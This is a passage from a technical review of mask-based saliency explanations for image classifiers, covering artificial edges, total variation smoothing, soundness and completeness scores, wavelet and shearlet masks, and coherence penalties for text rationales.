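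FGVis filters gradients to keep the search from creating evidence that the original image lacks. It blocks the gradient through any neuron whose activation in the masked image is outside the range between zero and its activation in the original. In the 16-pixel row, a detector for a fall in brightness between pixels 5 and 6 is inactive in the original, so its gradient would not push the mask toward creating a fall there.

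With this filter, most of the highlighted pixels in GoogLeNet's masks formed edges of the object. Wagner and colleagues judged this by eye and did not count how many pixels lay on image edges. They also found more pronounced edges in masks for VGG-16 than for the other three networks they tried.

Wagner and colleagues' colour experiment shows that how strongly masks concentrate on edges depends on the class. VGG-16's masks for minivans concentrated on edges and preserved little of the vehicles' colour, while those for school buses kept much of the yellow. To check whether colour mattered less for minivans, they rearranged the colour channels of correctly classified images. On average, 83.3% of the 21 minivans kept their label, compared with 8.3% of the 42 school buses. Both classes' masks were made with an L1 size penalty, so the difference between them is consistent with the model's response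 determining where the masks lie.

### Edges that the mask creates

A mask can also add image edges. With a black fill, a single kept pixel from the bright part of the row produces a rise and a fall in brightness, both next to that pixel. If the detector accepts one rise and one fall anywhere in the row, this pixel is enough. Its penalty is λ1 + 2λ2, which is lower than the penalty for the two pairs or the filled interval for any positive λ1, so total variation does not rule out this solution. A white fill rules it out because the kept pixel then has the same brightness as its surroundings.

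The same mask can preserve a real edge and add an artificial one. Keeping pixels 4 and 5 with a black fill preserves the real rise between them but adds an artificial fall between 5 and 6. The height of an artificial edge depends on the fill. A pixel of brightness 200 differs from black by 200 but from a mid-grey of 128 by only 72, while a pixel of brightness 20 differs from black by 20 and from the mid-grey by 108.

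*Masking Improves Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for ConvNets, and Saliency Tells You Where* (2023), which trains convolutional networks on masked pictures, calls the boundaries between masked and unmasked patches "parasitic edges". It argues that the networks may learn these boundaries because their filters are good at capturing edges. To make the boundaries less prominent, it fills the masked patches with a strongly blurred copy of the picture or with its average colour.

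Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how such patterns affect a trained classifier by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet pictures and recording a ResNet-50's labels. As they masked more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the picture masked, the labels had little to do with the original ones. The network often changed its label even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first, so the loss of evidence alone does not explain the errors.

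Removing half of the 196 patches at random creates a boundary of about 2,900 pixel sides, compared with 224 for removing the left half of the picture. The resulting grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. Jain and colleagues' result shows that a masking pattern can act as evidence, but because they did not optimise these masks, it does not show that a mask search will use such patterns.

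Wagner and colleagues tested whether a mask search can create evidence for a class that is not in the image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they searched for a mask that would make the network predict such a class, usually the one with the lowest predicted probability. The search started from a fully masked image and had no size penalty. It succeeded for every image on all four networks without the gradient filter, but for at most 0.2% of images with it.

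They repeated the test on a plain black picture, which has no image edges. Because the fill was grey, the mask could still draw shapes by mixing black and grey in each colour channel. Without the filter, the search produced all 998 target classes on every network, and every image edge in those results came from the mask.

These tests used classes absent from the image, whereas an explanation normally concerns the class that the model predicted. The search may still invent evidence for a predicted class, because invented evidence can replace real evidence that takes up more pixels. For a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, the mask for the correct class was much sparser without the filter than with it. Wagner and colleagues assume that the search had added structures that let it keep fewer pixels. This is plausible, but one example does not show how common the effect is.

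Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, define explanation artefacts as artificial edges. They fitted masks with an L1 penalty and no smoothness term, and filled the masked parts with random noise that matched the picture's mean and spread. For a photograph of a barn, the result contained an artificial barn made of edges that the photograph lacks. The artefact appeared even though each step of the search averaged over 16 draws of noise.

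These masks also had far more artificial edges than smooth masks, as measured by Kolek and colleagues' hallucination score on 500 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18 classifier. The comparison counts these edges but does not measure how much they contribute to the class score.

### Fong and Vedaldi's artefacts and remedies

Fong and Vedaldi had already seen artificial shapes in deletion masks. Besides the shapes in the sky described earlier, they show a mask that adds structured swirls along the rim of a cup. The rim is a real image edge, but the swirls were not in the original image. With the mask applied, GoogLeNet no longer recognises the picture.

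Both masks had a total variation term, although the weights for the cup were a tenth of the defaults. The examples therefore show that a weak smoothness penalty can fail, but do not directly test what happens without one.

They found constant and noise fills more prone to artefacts than blur, because those fills can create sharp colour contrasts. The cup example shows that a blurred fill does not fully prevent artefacts, since that search applied all three fills together. Their other remedies were random shifts of the picture (jitter), total variation and a blurred low-resolution mask. They also blurred the rim of the disc used as the starting mask, so that the disc would not trigger artefacts.

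Suppose jitter moves the picture in the 16-pixel row to the right by 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels while the mask stays still. To cover both pixels of each jump at every shift, the mask must keep pixels 4 to 8 for the first jump and 12 to 16 for the second. The gap between the two groups shrinks from six pixels to three, so filling it lowers the total penalty once λ2 exceeds 1.5λ1, rather than 3λ1 without jitter. Jitter thickens the strokes, but they still do not join when λ2 = 0.

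Jitter also gives little protection in a uniform sky. When the picture moves, the sky behind the mask looks the same, so shapes drawn there reach the classifier unchanged. Low resolution and blur soften such shapes because they act on the mask itself.

A mask that relies on an artificial edge should work less well when the fill changes. Fong and Vedaldi ran a test of this kind on 5,000 ImageNet images. They blurred their final masks again, thresholded them to 0 and 1, and applied them with the constant, noise and blurred fills. The class score fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the masks had found regions that matter regardless of the fill. All the masks came from the regularised method, so the test does not show how unsmoothed masks would have performed.

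### Isolated speckles

Small differences in evidence between neighbouring pixels are enough to produce some scattered pixels that neither follow an outline nor form a recognisable shape. Suppose five pixels in a row add 0.15, 0.09, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.15 to the prediction term, and λ1 is 0.1. L1 keeps the first, third and fifth pixels and drops the other two, although all five carry similar evidence.

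| Kept pixels | Evidence minus size penalty | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First, third and fifth | 0.15 | 6 |
| All five | 0.13 | 2 |

Keeping all five loses 0.02 but saves 4λ2, so it is better when λ2 exceeds 0.005, or 0.05λ1. The outline in the 16-pixel row filled in only when λ2 reached 3λ1, a ratio of λ2 to λ1 that is 60 times as high. A small weight on total variation can therefore remove speckles but leave outlines hollow.

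*EXP-CAM* reports that its area term, an L1 penalty, often produces "sparse, non-contiguous speckles" when used alone. It adds total variation to make the masks easier to interpret, but notes that a minimal mask does not strictly require it. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), which describes the same approach, also uses total variation to suppress isolated pixels.

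The observation is informative because *EXP-CAM* already has two features that might have prevented speckles. A U-Net, a network often used for segmentation, generates the mask, so the search does not set each pixel independently. The objective also compares the classifier's internal activations on the masked and original pictures, which penalises artificial edges if they activate previously inactive neurons. However, the published examples of different weights include no mask made with the area term alone, and the paper does not measure how often speckles occur. *SSplain*'s ablation on retinal images offers some numerical support, since total variation together with a size limit gave the largest connected pieces.

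A regular pattern of dots can come from the network's architecture. FGVis masks for ResNet-50 have a fine grid pattern, which is fainter but still visible outside the object. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which the suspected cause is the network's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, but they leave the question open.

A scattered mask does not necessarily mean the search failed, because scattered pixels can also be enough for a classifier to make a confident prediction. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) removes pixels from each picture while trying to preserve the model's confidence in its prediction, with no term that favours neighbouring pixels. For a sample of CIFAR-10 pictures, the classifiers were at least 99% confident when given only the small subsets that remained. The method sets removed pixels to zero,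 so artificial edges may have contributed to that confidence.

### Vision transformers and patch masks

Networks that use attention can give less scattered masks even when each pixel has its own mask value. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applied FGVis to several networks using the same picture of a dog. VGG's mask concentrated on the dog's head and on edges, while masks for newer architectures modelled on transformers were smoother and denser.

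Two of these newer networks, ConvFormer and HpxFormer, use convolutions throughout, and their masks still depended on edges. The masks for the versions with attention layers in the last two stages no longer did, and gave more weight to the inside of the dog than to its border. They also highlighted the roof of a house, which contains little detail. The paper suggests a link to earlier findings that transformers can use uninformative parts of a picture to store other information.

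These results come from one photograph, and the L1 weight could differ between networks, so differences in density are hard to interpret. But the mask method was the same throughout, so the change from edges to interiors is some evidence that the concentration on outlines is specific to certain networks and does not come from L1 alone.

Patch masks limit scatter by assigning one value to each patch, often of 16 by 16 pixels. They cannot keep an image edge and drop the uniform area beside it if both lie in the same patch. A patch of this size has 256 pixels and a boundary of 64, while 256 isolated pixels have a boundary of 1,024, so the patch grid reduces the longest possible boundary for a given area to a sixteenth. As with any coarse grid, the selected patches can still be scattered across the image.

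VISION DIFFMASK's objective has no smoothness term, yet Nalmpantis and colleagues report that the patches it selects are largely contiguous. It tends to leave out smooth parts of the main object, as one would expect if uniform interiors are redundant. The contiguity may come from attention as well as the patch grid, because a network predicts the mask from the transformer's internal states, where attention has already mixed information from different patches. No experiment has separated these two effects by using pixel masks on the same transformer.

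A transformer can also process a picture with some patches missing, so it needs no fill, and there are no jumps in brightness between the picture and a fill. When Jain and colleagues removed patches from the input to a small vision transformer, the predicted label usually stayed the same even with large parts of the picture missing. When the label changed, the new one was still related to the original. However, the comparison with ResNet-50 changes both the network and the method of removal, so it does not show how much each contributes.

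Fong and Vedaldi's settings for masks inside VGG-16 suggest that coarse grids need less smoothing in general. These masks cover a layer's internal activations and not the pixels of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi neither enlarged nor blurred them, and chose different weights for different layers:

| Mask grid | L1 weight | TV weight | TV weight divided by L1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 200 |
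| 56 × 56 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 13 × 13 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

They note that smaller grids need a stronger L1 penalty and weaker total variation. Part of the change is geometric, since halving a grid's width divides a shape's area by four but its boundary only by two, both counted in mask elements. The coarser grids also belong to deeper layers, where each element summarises a large part of the picture, so the table cannot separate the effect of grid size from that of the layer.

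## What smoothing gains and what it loses

Total variation removes scattered pixels whether they reflect the model's reliance on image edges or are artifacts of the search. Designers often justify it by how the mask looks. Suhail and colleagues want contiguous regions, and Formby and colleagues want coherent edges in the mask and graded values near its boundary. Neither aim is evidence that a smoother mask describes the model better.

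The evidence suggests that smoothing makes it harder to find convincing masks for labels the model does not give, which could make masks more faithful to the model. But smoothing also seems to make masks include pixels the model ignores, which makes them less faithful.

### Masks that support the wrong label

The usual check on a preservation mask is to keep the selected pixels, fill the rest with grey and see whether the model still gives the same label. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that passing this check does not show that the kept pixels caused the prediction, because the positions of the grey pixels can also carry information. The search uses the label to choose those positions, so the pattern they form can itself be evidence for the label.

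They demonstrate this on CIFAR-10. Their classifier gave a picture of a ship a probability of at least 99% for "ship" and at most 0.001% for "cat". They then searched for a mask that would support "cat". The probability of "cat", averaged as the share of kept pixels grew from none to all, was 0.18. For a picture of a bird, a mask for "frog" reached 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the mask that supported "bird". The search included a total variation term for both pictures. If a method can find a mask that supports "frog" almost as well as another supports "bird", its mask for "bird" is weak evidence about what the classifier used.

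### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can prove no false one. Here the statement is "the model gives this picture the label a", and its degree of truth is f(a), the probability that the model gives to a on the full picture. The strength of the mask as a proof is A(a), the area under the insertion curve with a grey fill. This is the average probability of a over all numbers of kept pixels, with the highest mask values kept first. For each label,

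completeness = min(A(a)/f(a), 1)

soundness = min(f(a)/A(a), 1)

Completeness is low when the mask fails to support a label that the model gives. Soundness is low when the mask supports a label more strongly than the full picture does. Gupta and colleagues take the lowest value over the labels for each picture, then average these values over all pictures.

Thresholds keep tiny probabilities from dominating the scores. The soundness formula replaces any f(a) below ε with ε. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the frog mask's soundness from about 0.001 to 0.14. The paper uses both values of ε, so its soundness scores can be compared only within an experiment.

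In one of the paper's examples, the model labels a photograph "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. The last two columns give the lower of the two labels' scores.

| Mask | A for "desk" | A for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues' method | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

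The lightly smoothed masks are the most complete, but the mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles that label's probability. Increasing the TV weight tenfold nearly removes this exaggeration and hardly weakens the support for "desk".

### How total variation changes the two scores

For their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues fitted masks to 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 classifier. The objective combined the negative log probability of the label with L1 and total variation penalties. They filled the masked-out areas with content from other training pictures, using ten at each of 2,000 steps, so a mask had to keep enough of the original picture for the classifier to favour its label despite the contents of a second picture. By default, they optimised a 56 by 56 mask and enlarged it by a factor of four.

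| Mask | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV weight 0.01, enlarged | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| TV weight 0.001, enlarged | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| TV weight 0.01, full resolution | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| TV weight 0.01, enlarged, grey fill in the search | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's method | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
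| Random ranking of pixels | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Stronger smoothing and a coarser grid each raised soundness by about 0.2 or more, while completeness fell by only 0.02 or 0.03. Insertion and deletion both became slightly worse, so a researcher who looked only at those two tests would conclude that smoothing is harmful.

Fong and Vedaldi's method also has a smoothness term and a coarse grid, but its soundness is only 0.60, so these features do not guarantee soundness at every setting.

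Every row in the Imagenette table uses total variation, but the paper's supplementary experiments include results without it. Those experiments cover only the two most probable labels, with ε = 0.1.

| Pictures and network | TV weight | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
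| | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, full resolution | 0 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, enlarged mask | 0 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On ImageNet at full resolution, total variation lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.76, and on CIFAR-100 the largest weight lowered it by 0.25. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which fits Imagenette but not these two datasets. The gains in soundness were larger than the losses in completeness. On ImageNet, total variation raised soundness more than the coarser grid did, and adding the grid to total variation raised it by only another 0.05.

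Smoothing is still needed with random fills. These masks, too, were found using other pictures as fill, but without total variation, soundness on CIFAR-100 was only 0.35 even when the test used other pictures instead of grey.

### What the soundness score misses

A random ranking of the pixels has a soundness of 0.69 on Imagenette, higher than that of the lightly smoothed masks. A useless mask supports no label, including the wrong ones, so high soundness means little unless completeness is also high.

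A method can also raise its soundness by returning the same mask for every label. Phang and colleagues' method does this because its explainer network never receives the label. It scores 0.84 on soundness without optimizing any mask to support a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same shortcut to their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. They therefore suggest also measuring completeness for the less probable labels, which exposes the shortcut.

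Some soundness scores are low because class probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a classifier assigns weights of 67 to "desk", 13 to "desktop computer" and 20 to everything else, then divides each weight by the total to get probabilities. Hiding part of the desk might halve its weight to 33.5. The probability of "desktop computer" then rises from 0.13 to 13/66.5, or about 0.20, and the soundness score drops to 0.67, even though the mask has not added any evidence for the computer.

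The same difficulty affects pictures with several objects. Gupta and colleagues show photographs of elephants and zebras in which the classifier strongly prefers one animal. Their method finds a sensible mask for each animal, which they present as a benefit of making masks for every label. But under their definition, the mask for the less probable animal can count against soundness. They leave open the extension to several correct labels.

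### The interval theorem

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a smoothness constraint can ensure soundness in a setting without images. A linear classifier multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum. The input vector x and the weight vector w both have length 1, and none of their entries exceeds 10/√d in absolute value. If y is the predicted label, 1 or −1, the margin γ is y times the sum. Masking an input sets it to zero.

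Without a constraint, a search can support the wrong label by keeping only inputs that count against the prediction. The theorem allows only intervals, which are runs of neighbouring inputs. An interval has a total variation of at most 2, one for each end. After a random shuffle of the inputs:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, there is an interval of length of order (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) that supports the predicted label.
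- With probability at least 1 − δ, no interval of length of order (1/γ²)·log(d/δ) supports the opposite label.

After the shuffle, the proof can treat an interval's L inputs as a random sample of all d inputs. The average input favours the predicted label, so the chance that the sample favours the opposite label falls exponentially with γ²L. There are at most d intervals of a given length, so summing this chance over them multiplies it by at most d. The required length includes a logarithm of d to offset this factor.

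Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs each add 1 to the sum and the other 400 each subtract 1, which gives a margin of 0.2 in the theorem's units. If the only limit on a mask is that it keeps 301 inputs, it can choose them all from the 400 that subtract 1 and support the wrong label. If the inputs are randomly shuffled, the sum over an interval of length 301 has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 14, so the interval supports the wrong label with a probability of about 0.00001. There are only 700 such intervals, so the chance that any of them supports the wrong label is below 1%.

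This guarantee comes from limiting the search to 700 masks instead of more than 10^260. It would still hold if the pixels of a photograph were shuffled, destroying every object and outline, so it does not depend on neighbouring inputs belonging together. It would also hold if the search chose from 700 scattered masks drawn at random before anyone saw the input.

Without the shuffle, the guarantee can fail. If the 400 negative inputs lie side by side, an interval inside them supports the wrong label. Photographs often have this structure, because the evidence for a label such as "desktop computer" is concentrated where the computer stands. The theorem explains why restricting the search helps, but it gives no reason to prefer contiguous masks to any other small family of masks.

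It also shows that a sound mask may give very little information. In the example, nearly every shuffle leaves all 700 intervals supporting the right label, so the interval the search returns doesn't indicate where the important inputs are.

### Irrelevant detail inside a smooth mask

A smooth mask must treat neighbouring pixels alike, even if the model uses only some of them. Kolek and colleagues object that the pattern a classifier relies on often overlaps with patterns that do not affect it. In one of their examples, an image of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the harp also keeps parts of the child, so a reader cannot tell whether the classifier needed the player to recognise the instrument. Their method, ShearletX, keeps the harp without the child, which indicates that the harp is enough.

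Even a mask with a separate value for every pixel cannot always separate two patterns, because a pixel can belong to both. ShearletX therefore masks the components of an image instead of its pixels.

For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 7, 3 and 1 has an average of 5. The left pair averages 3 above this and the right pair 3 below. Within each pair, the left pixel is 1 above the pair's average and the right pixel 1 below. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 1 therefore describe the row completely. They are the coefficients of the simplest kind of wavelet, a small pattern with a position and a scale.

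| Coefficients kept | Resulting row | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 9, 7, 3, 1 | Everything |
| 5, 3, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 2, 2 | The large step without the texture |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 6, 4, 6, 4 | The texture without the large step |

A pixel mask cannot produce the last two rows by keeping or blacking out pixels, because every pixel contains part of both the step and the texture.

### From CartoonX to ShearletX

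CartoonX, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, puts an L1 penalty on a mask over wavelet coefficients. The penalty charges the same for every coefficient, but a coarse coefficient can affect a thousand pixels or more, while a fine one affects only a few. CartoonX can therefore keep large blurry areas at little expense. WaveletX adds a second L1 penalty, on the picture that the kept coefficients produce. It maximises

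class probability − λ1·(sum of the mask) − λ2·(sum of absolute pixel values in the explanation)

Kolek and colleagues report that this second penalty removes the blurry areas. A smooth area now stays only if the classifier needs it.

ShearletX uses the same objective with shearlets, which are elongated patterns at many scales and orientations. A few shearlets can therefore represent a long edge that would take many wavelets. The explanation keeps colour only where it matters, for example the green of a frog. Neither ShearletX nor WaveletX includes a smoothness term.

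The shearlet representation has 49 coefficients for each pixel in each colour channel. The three channels share one mask, which still has about 3.2 million values for a 256 by 256 picture. With a small MobileNet classifier, ShearletX took 54 seconds per picture, compared with 12 for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues and 8 for WaveletX.

### Why coefficient masks create few edges

A uniform row of pixels, 5, 5, 5 and 5, has the coefficients 5, 0, 0 and 0. A mask on the coefficients can only shrink them, so the zeros stay zero and the row stays uniform. A pixel mask with a black fill can turn the same row into 5, 0, 5 and 0.

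Kolek and colleagues prove a general version for continuous images, in which every edge in the masked image already exists in the original, at the same place and in the same direction. As the scale becomes finer, some shearlet coefficients stay comparatively large at an edge, but where the image is smooth they shrink faster than any power of the scale. Multiplying them by mask values of at most 1 cannot slow this shrinking, so it cannot create an edge. By a similar theorem for wavelets, masking creates no new points where the image changes abruptly.

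The argument is more secure for wavelets than for shearlets. The shearlet proof assumes that the masked coefficients are exactly the coefficients of the masked image. This is true for the wavelet basis in the second theorem, where the coefficients are independent of each other. But shearlet coefficients overlap heavily, so after masking they usually don't match the coefficients of any image, and the proof needs a further step.

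On a pixel grid, the result holds only approximately. For example, if a mask removes the two finest coefficients of the simple wavelet used above, the gradually rising row 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, which has a jump that the original lacks. The smoother wavelets that the theorem requires reduce this effect.

The theorem also covers only the explanation the reader sees, in which the removed coefficients are zero. During the search, noise replaces those coefficients, and the classifier scores the resulting picture, which can contain edges from the noise.

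Finally, a mask can select real edges that together form a misleading shape. When a classifier mistook coat hangers for a crab, Kolek and colleagues could see the crab in the ShearletX explanation. This is informative because the classifier did give that label. But the same search might also find a crab in the hangers for a classifier that labelled them correctly. The paper's scores cover only the predicted label, so they don't measure this aspect of soundness.

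### The hallucination and conciseness-preciseness scores

Kolek and colleagues use an edge detector to measure artificial edges. Their hallucination score is

(edge pixels in the explanation but not in the picture) / (edge pixels in the picture)

If an image has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 100 new ones, the score is 0.05. Edges that the explanation leaves out don't affect the score.

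The conciseness-preciseness score is the share of the class probability kept divided by the share of the picture's information kept. The paper measures information in three ways. Two are L1 norms, one of the pixel values and one of the coefficients that the method masks. The third is the exponential of the entropy of the squared coefficients, after these are scaled to sum to 1, and it gives the effective number of coefficients in use.

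The difference matters for dimmed masks. Suppose a picture has 100 equally bright pixels and the class probability stays the same under both of these masks:

| Mask | Score with L1 | Score with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 pixels at 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Only the entropy version distinguishes the two masks, because dividing by the sum cancels uniform dimming.

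In Kolek and colleagues' comparison on 500 ImageNet pictures, the unsmoothed pixel masks had both very high hallucination scores and the best entropy-based conciseness-preciseness scores. Fong and colleagues' smooth masks created almost no edges. ShearletX and WaveletX created somewhat more, though far fewer than the unsmoothed pixel masks. ShearletX beat the smooth masks and WaveletX on all three versions of the conciseness-preciseness score. It also beat the smooth masks when the classifier was a MobileNet, and when the smooth masks kept 5%, 10% or 20% of the picture.

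These results show that a method can drop the smoothness term without filling its explanations with artificial edges. They are weaker evidence that smoothness itself makes masks keep more of the picture than necessary, because the smooth masks had a fixed area. If brightness is spread evenly and the class probability does not change, a mask that keeps 20% of the picture scores about 5 on the pixel L1 version, and one that keeps 5% scores about 20, even if a much smaller area would be enough for the classifier. A fairer comparison would use the smallest sufficient smooth mask for each picture.

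Kolek and colleagues reject the unsmoothed pixel masks because of their artificial edges. But the hallucination score only counts those edges, so it cannot measure how much of the masks' conciseness depends on them.

The choice of measure can change the ranking. Uendes and colleagues tested starting masks and found that WaveletX scored slightly higher than unsmoothed pixel masks when they measured information in pixels. When they used the coefficients that each method masks instead, WaveletX scored only 17, against 66 for the pixel masks. ShearletX scored highest on both measures, with 270 on coefficients. The experiment did not include smooth masks.

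If the class probability did not change, ShearletX's pixel-based score of 481 would mean the explanation kept about 0.2% of the picture's total pixel value. The score does not distinguish a few clear lines from a larger but very faint picture.

### Insertion and deletion as judges of smoothing

Insertion and deletion scores are not a neutral test of nearly binary masks, because such masks hardly rank the pixels. Uendes and colleagues tracked the insertion score minus the deletion score during the search for pixel masks, WaveletX and ShearletX. On 100 pictures, this difference peaked within the first few steps and then fell, for every starting mask tested. Taken at face value, this drop means that the masks became less faithful as the search improved them. Uendes and colleagues conclude that such scores are unsuitable for masks that do not rank their elements.

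Completeness and soundness share this weakness, because both use the insertion area. Gupta and colleagues found horizontal lines in some of their masked pictures, because many pixels had a mask value of 1 and the software broke the ties in a fixed order. A smoother mask with graded values near its boundary has fewer ties, so any difference in these scores may come partly from the ranking of pixels rather than the choice of region.

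This may also help to explain why total variation improved these scores for *SSplain* but slightly worsened them for VisionMask.

### When a scattered mask is accurate

A scattered mask may be right. If a classifier depends on outlines or fine texture, an accurate mask will consist of them. Gupta and colleagues recommend total variation, but they acknowledge that something a person sees as an artefact may be relevant to the network's decision.

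In the earlier row of 16 pixels, a strong total variation penalty makes the mask smoother but less accurate, because it adds six pixels that the detector ignores. Smoothing can also remove evidence that the model uses, such as thin whiskers or wires.

The colour-swapping experiment by Wagner and colleagues shows how to check a scattered mask independently. It tested a prediction drawn from the masks, that colour mattered more for school buses than for minivans. Because the test did not use the masks, it did not depend on a fill.

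Other checks can run during the search. Suhail and colleagues replace the area outside the mask with random backgrounds and penalise any loss of the original label, which discourages masks that work with only one fill. However, this does not test soundness. Gupta and colleagues' results with random pictures as fill show that a search can pass such a check and still produce masks that support wrong labels.

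The same dispute exists for other explanation methods. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) estimates a model's sensitivity by applying many random masks, and blurs those masks for large images. Changing neighbouring pixels together is more likely to remove a whole local pattern, which makes the pattern's effect easier to detect. The paper describes blurring as a trade-off between the usefulness and the correctness of the explanation, and recommends it only for inputs with many elements.

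### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the grain in gradient maps is largely real. Many image networks use ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. The corner at zero lets the network's output change sharply. Under simplifying assumptions, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between these sharp changes and the fine detail in the gradient map for inputs whose neighbouring values are correlated, as in images.

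They measure roughness by a map's average spatial frequency, which is high when values change quickly from pixel to pixel. A method's "explanation gap" is the difference in roughness between its map and the raw gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture. They also trained networks with a rounded version of ReLU. The table gives results on Imagenette, scaled by 10,000.

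| Network | Roughness, raw gradient | Roughness, SmoothGrad | Gap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Rounded ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |

Changing the network halved the roughness of the raw gradient without smoothing the explanation. SmoothGrad on the ordinary network reduced roughness less and introduced a gap. This supports the view that scatter in an explanation can reflect the model, and suggests that people who want simpler explanations could train smoother models.

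However, the gap is a limited measure of faithfulness because it compares only roughness. Any change in roughness counts as a loss, even if the smoothed map highlights the same objects. The experiment also concerns gradients, so it does not show that masks for the smoother networks would be less scattered.

The single outlines of Karimzadeh and colleagues matched annotated objects in COCO better but were not clearly more faithful to the model. The stricter shape may therefore make explanations tidier without making them more faithful.

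Wavelets are also used in explanation methods without masks. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2025) assigns importance to wavelet coefficients in audio, images and three-dimensional data, and its method matches or outperforms existing gradient-based methods. This supports using wavelets as a representation, but the comparison does not include smooth masks.

Tests on newer architectures have not settled whether the masks are sound. Trędowicz and colleagues evaluated masks on vision transformers with insertion, deletion and ROAD, a removal test that replaces pixels with more natural values than a constant colour. Their best setting reached 0.822 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion for a small transformer. These tests measure how well a mask supports or removes the predicted label, not whether the same search could find a mask that supports a different label.

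The direct evidence that total variation improves soundness comes from convolutional classifiers that are small by current standards, with between 10 and 1,000 labels. A larger model might be harder to mislead with a pattern of grey pixels, and smoothing would then help less. But if the model also has many more labels, there are more wrong labels for which the search could find a supporting mask.

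## Text, time series, graphs and network components

A total variation penalty makes sense only if some mask elements are closer to each other than to the rest. In an image, closeness is distance on the pixel grid. For other inputs, one can test whether closeness is meaningful by relabelling the elements and adjusting the model to match. Swapping two attention heads in the same transformer layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the order of the heads is arbitrary. Word order is meaningful because swapping two words changes the sentence.

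| Mask element | Its neighbours | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Adjacent pixels | 4 |
| Word | The previous and next word | 2 |
| Measurement at one time | The same measurement one step earlier and later | 2 |
| Graph link | Links that share a node with it | Varies |
| Attention head in a layer | None | 0 |

### Coherence in text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to rate beers from written reviews. An explainer network selects some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor receives only those words. For a 0/1 mask z, the penalty is

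λ1·(sum of z_t) + λ2·(sum of |z_t − z_(t−1)|)

The first sum is the L0 norm. The second, the coherence term, counts switches between kept and dropped words, so it is total variation in one dimension.

A phrase in the middle of a text has two ends, however long it is. Lei and colleagues set λ2 to 2λ1 for the beer reviews, so a phrase of L words adds (L + 4)·λ1 to the objective. That is 5λ1 for a single word and 14λ1 for ten words in a row. If each word improves the prediction term by g, the phrase survives when

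L·(g − λ1) > 2λ2

In a picture, total variation can erase a thin strip of any length, because the strip's boundary grows with its length. But in text, a phrase of weak evidence survives if g is greater than λ1 and the phrase is long enough, which means at least nine words when g = 1.5λ1.

The penalty also favors filling short gaps between selected phrases. Keeping n unneeded words between two phrases adds nλ1 and removes 2λ2, or 4λ1, so filling a gap of up to three words lowers the total penalty. Consider the sentence "The film was not, despite the reviews, good enough to recommend." If the predictor needs only "not" and "good", keeping them separately adds 10λ1, while keeping everything from "not" to "good" adds 9λ1, so the rationale also includes "despite the reviews". Word order is only a rough guide to which words belong together, and Lei and colleagues' own networks can combine words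 that are not adjacent.

### Expected counts and expected switches

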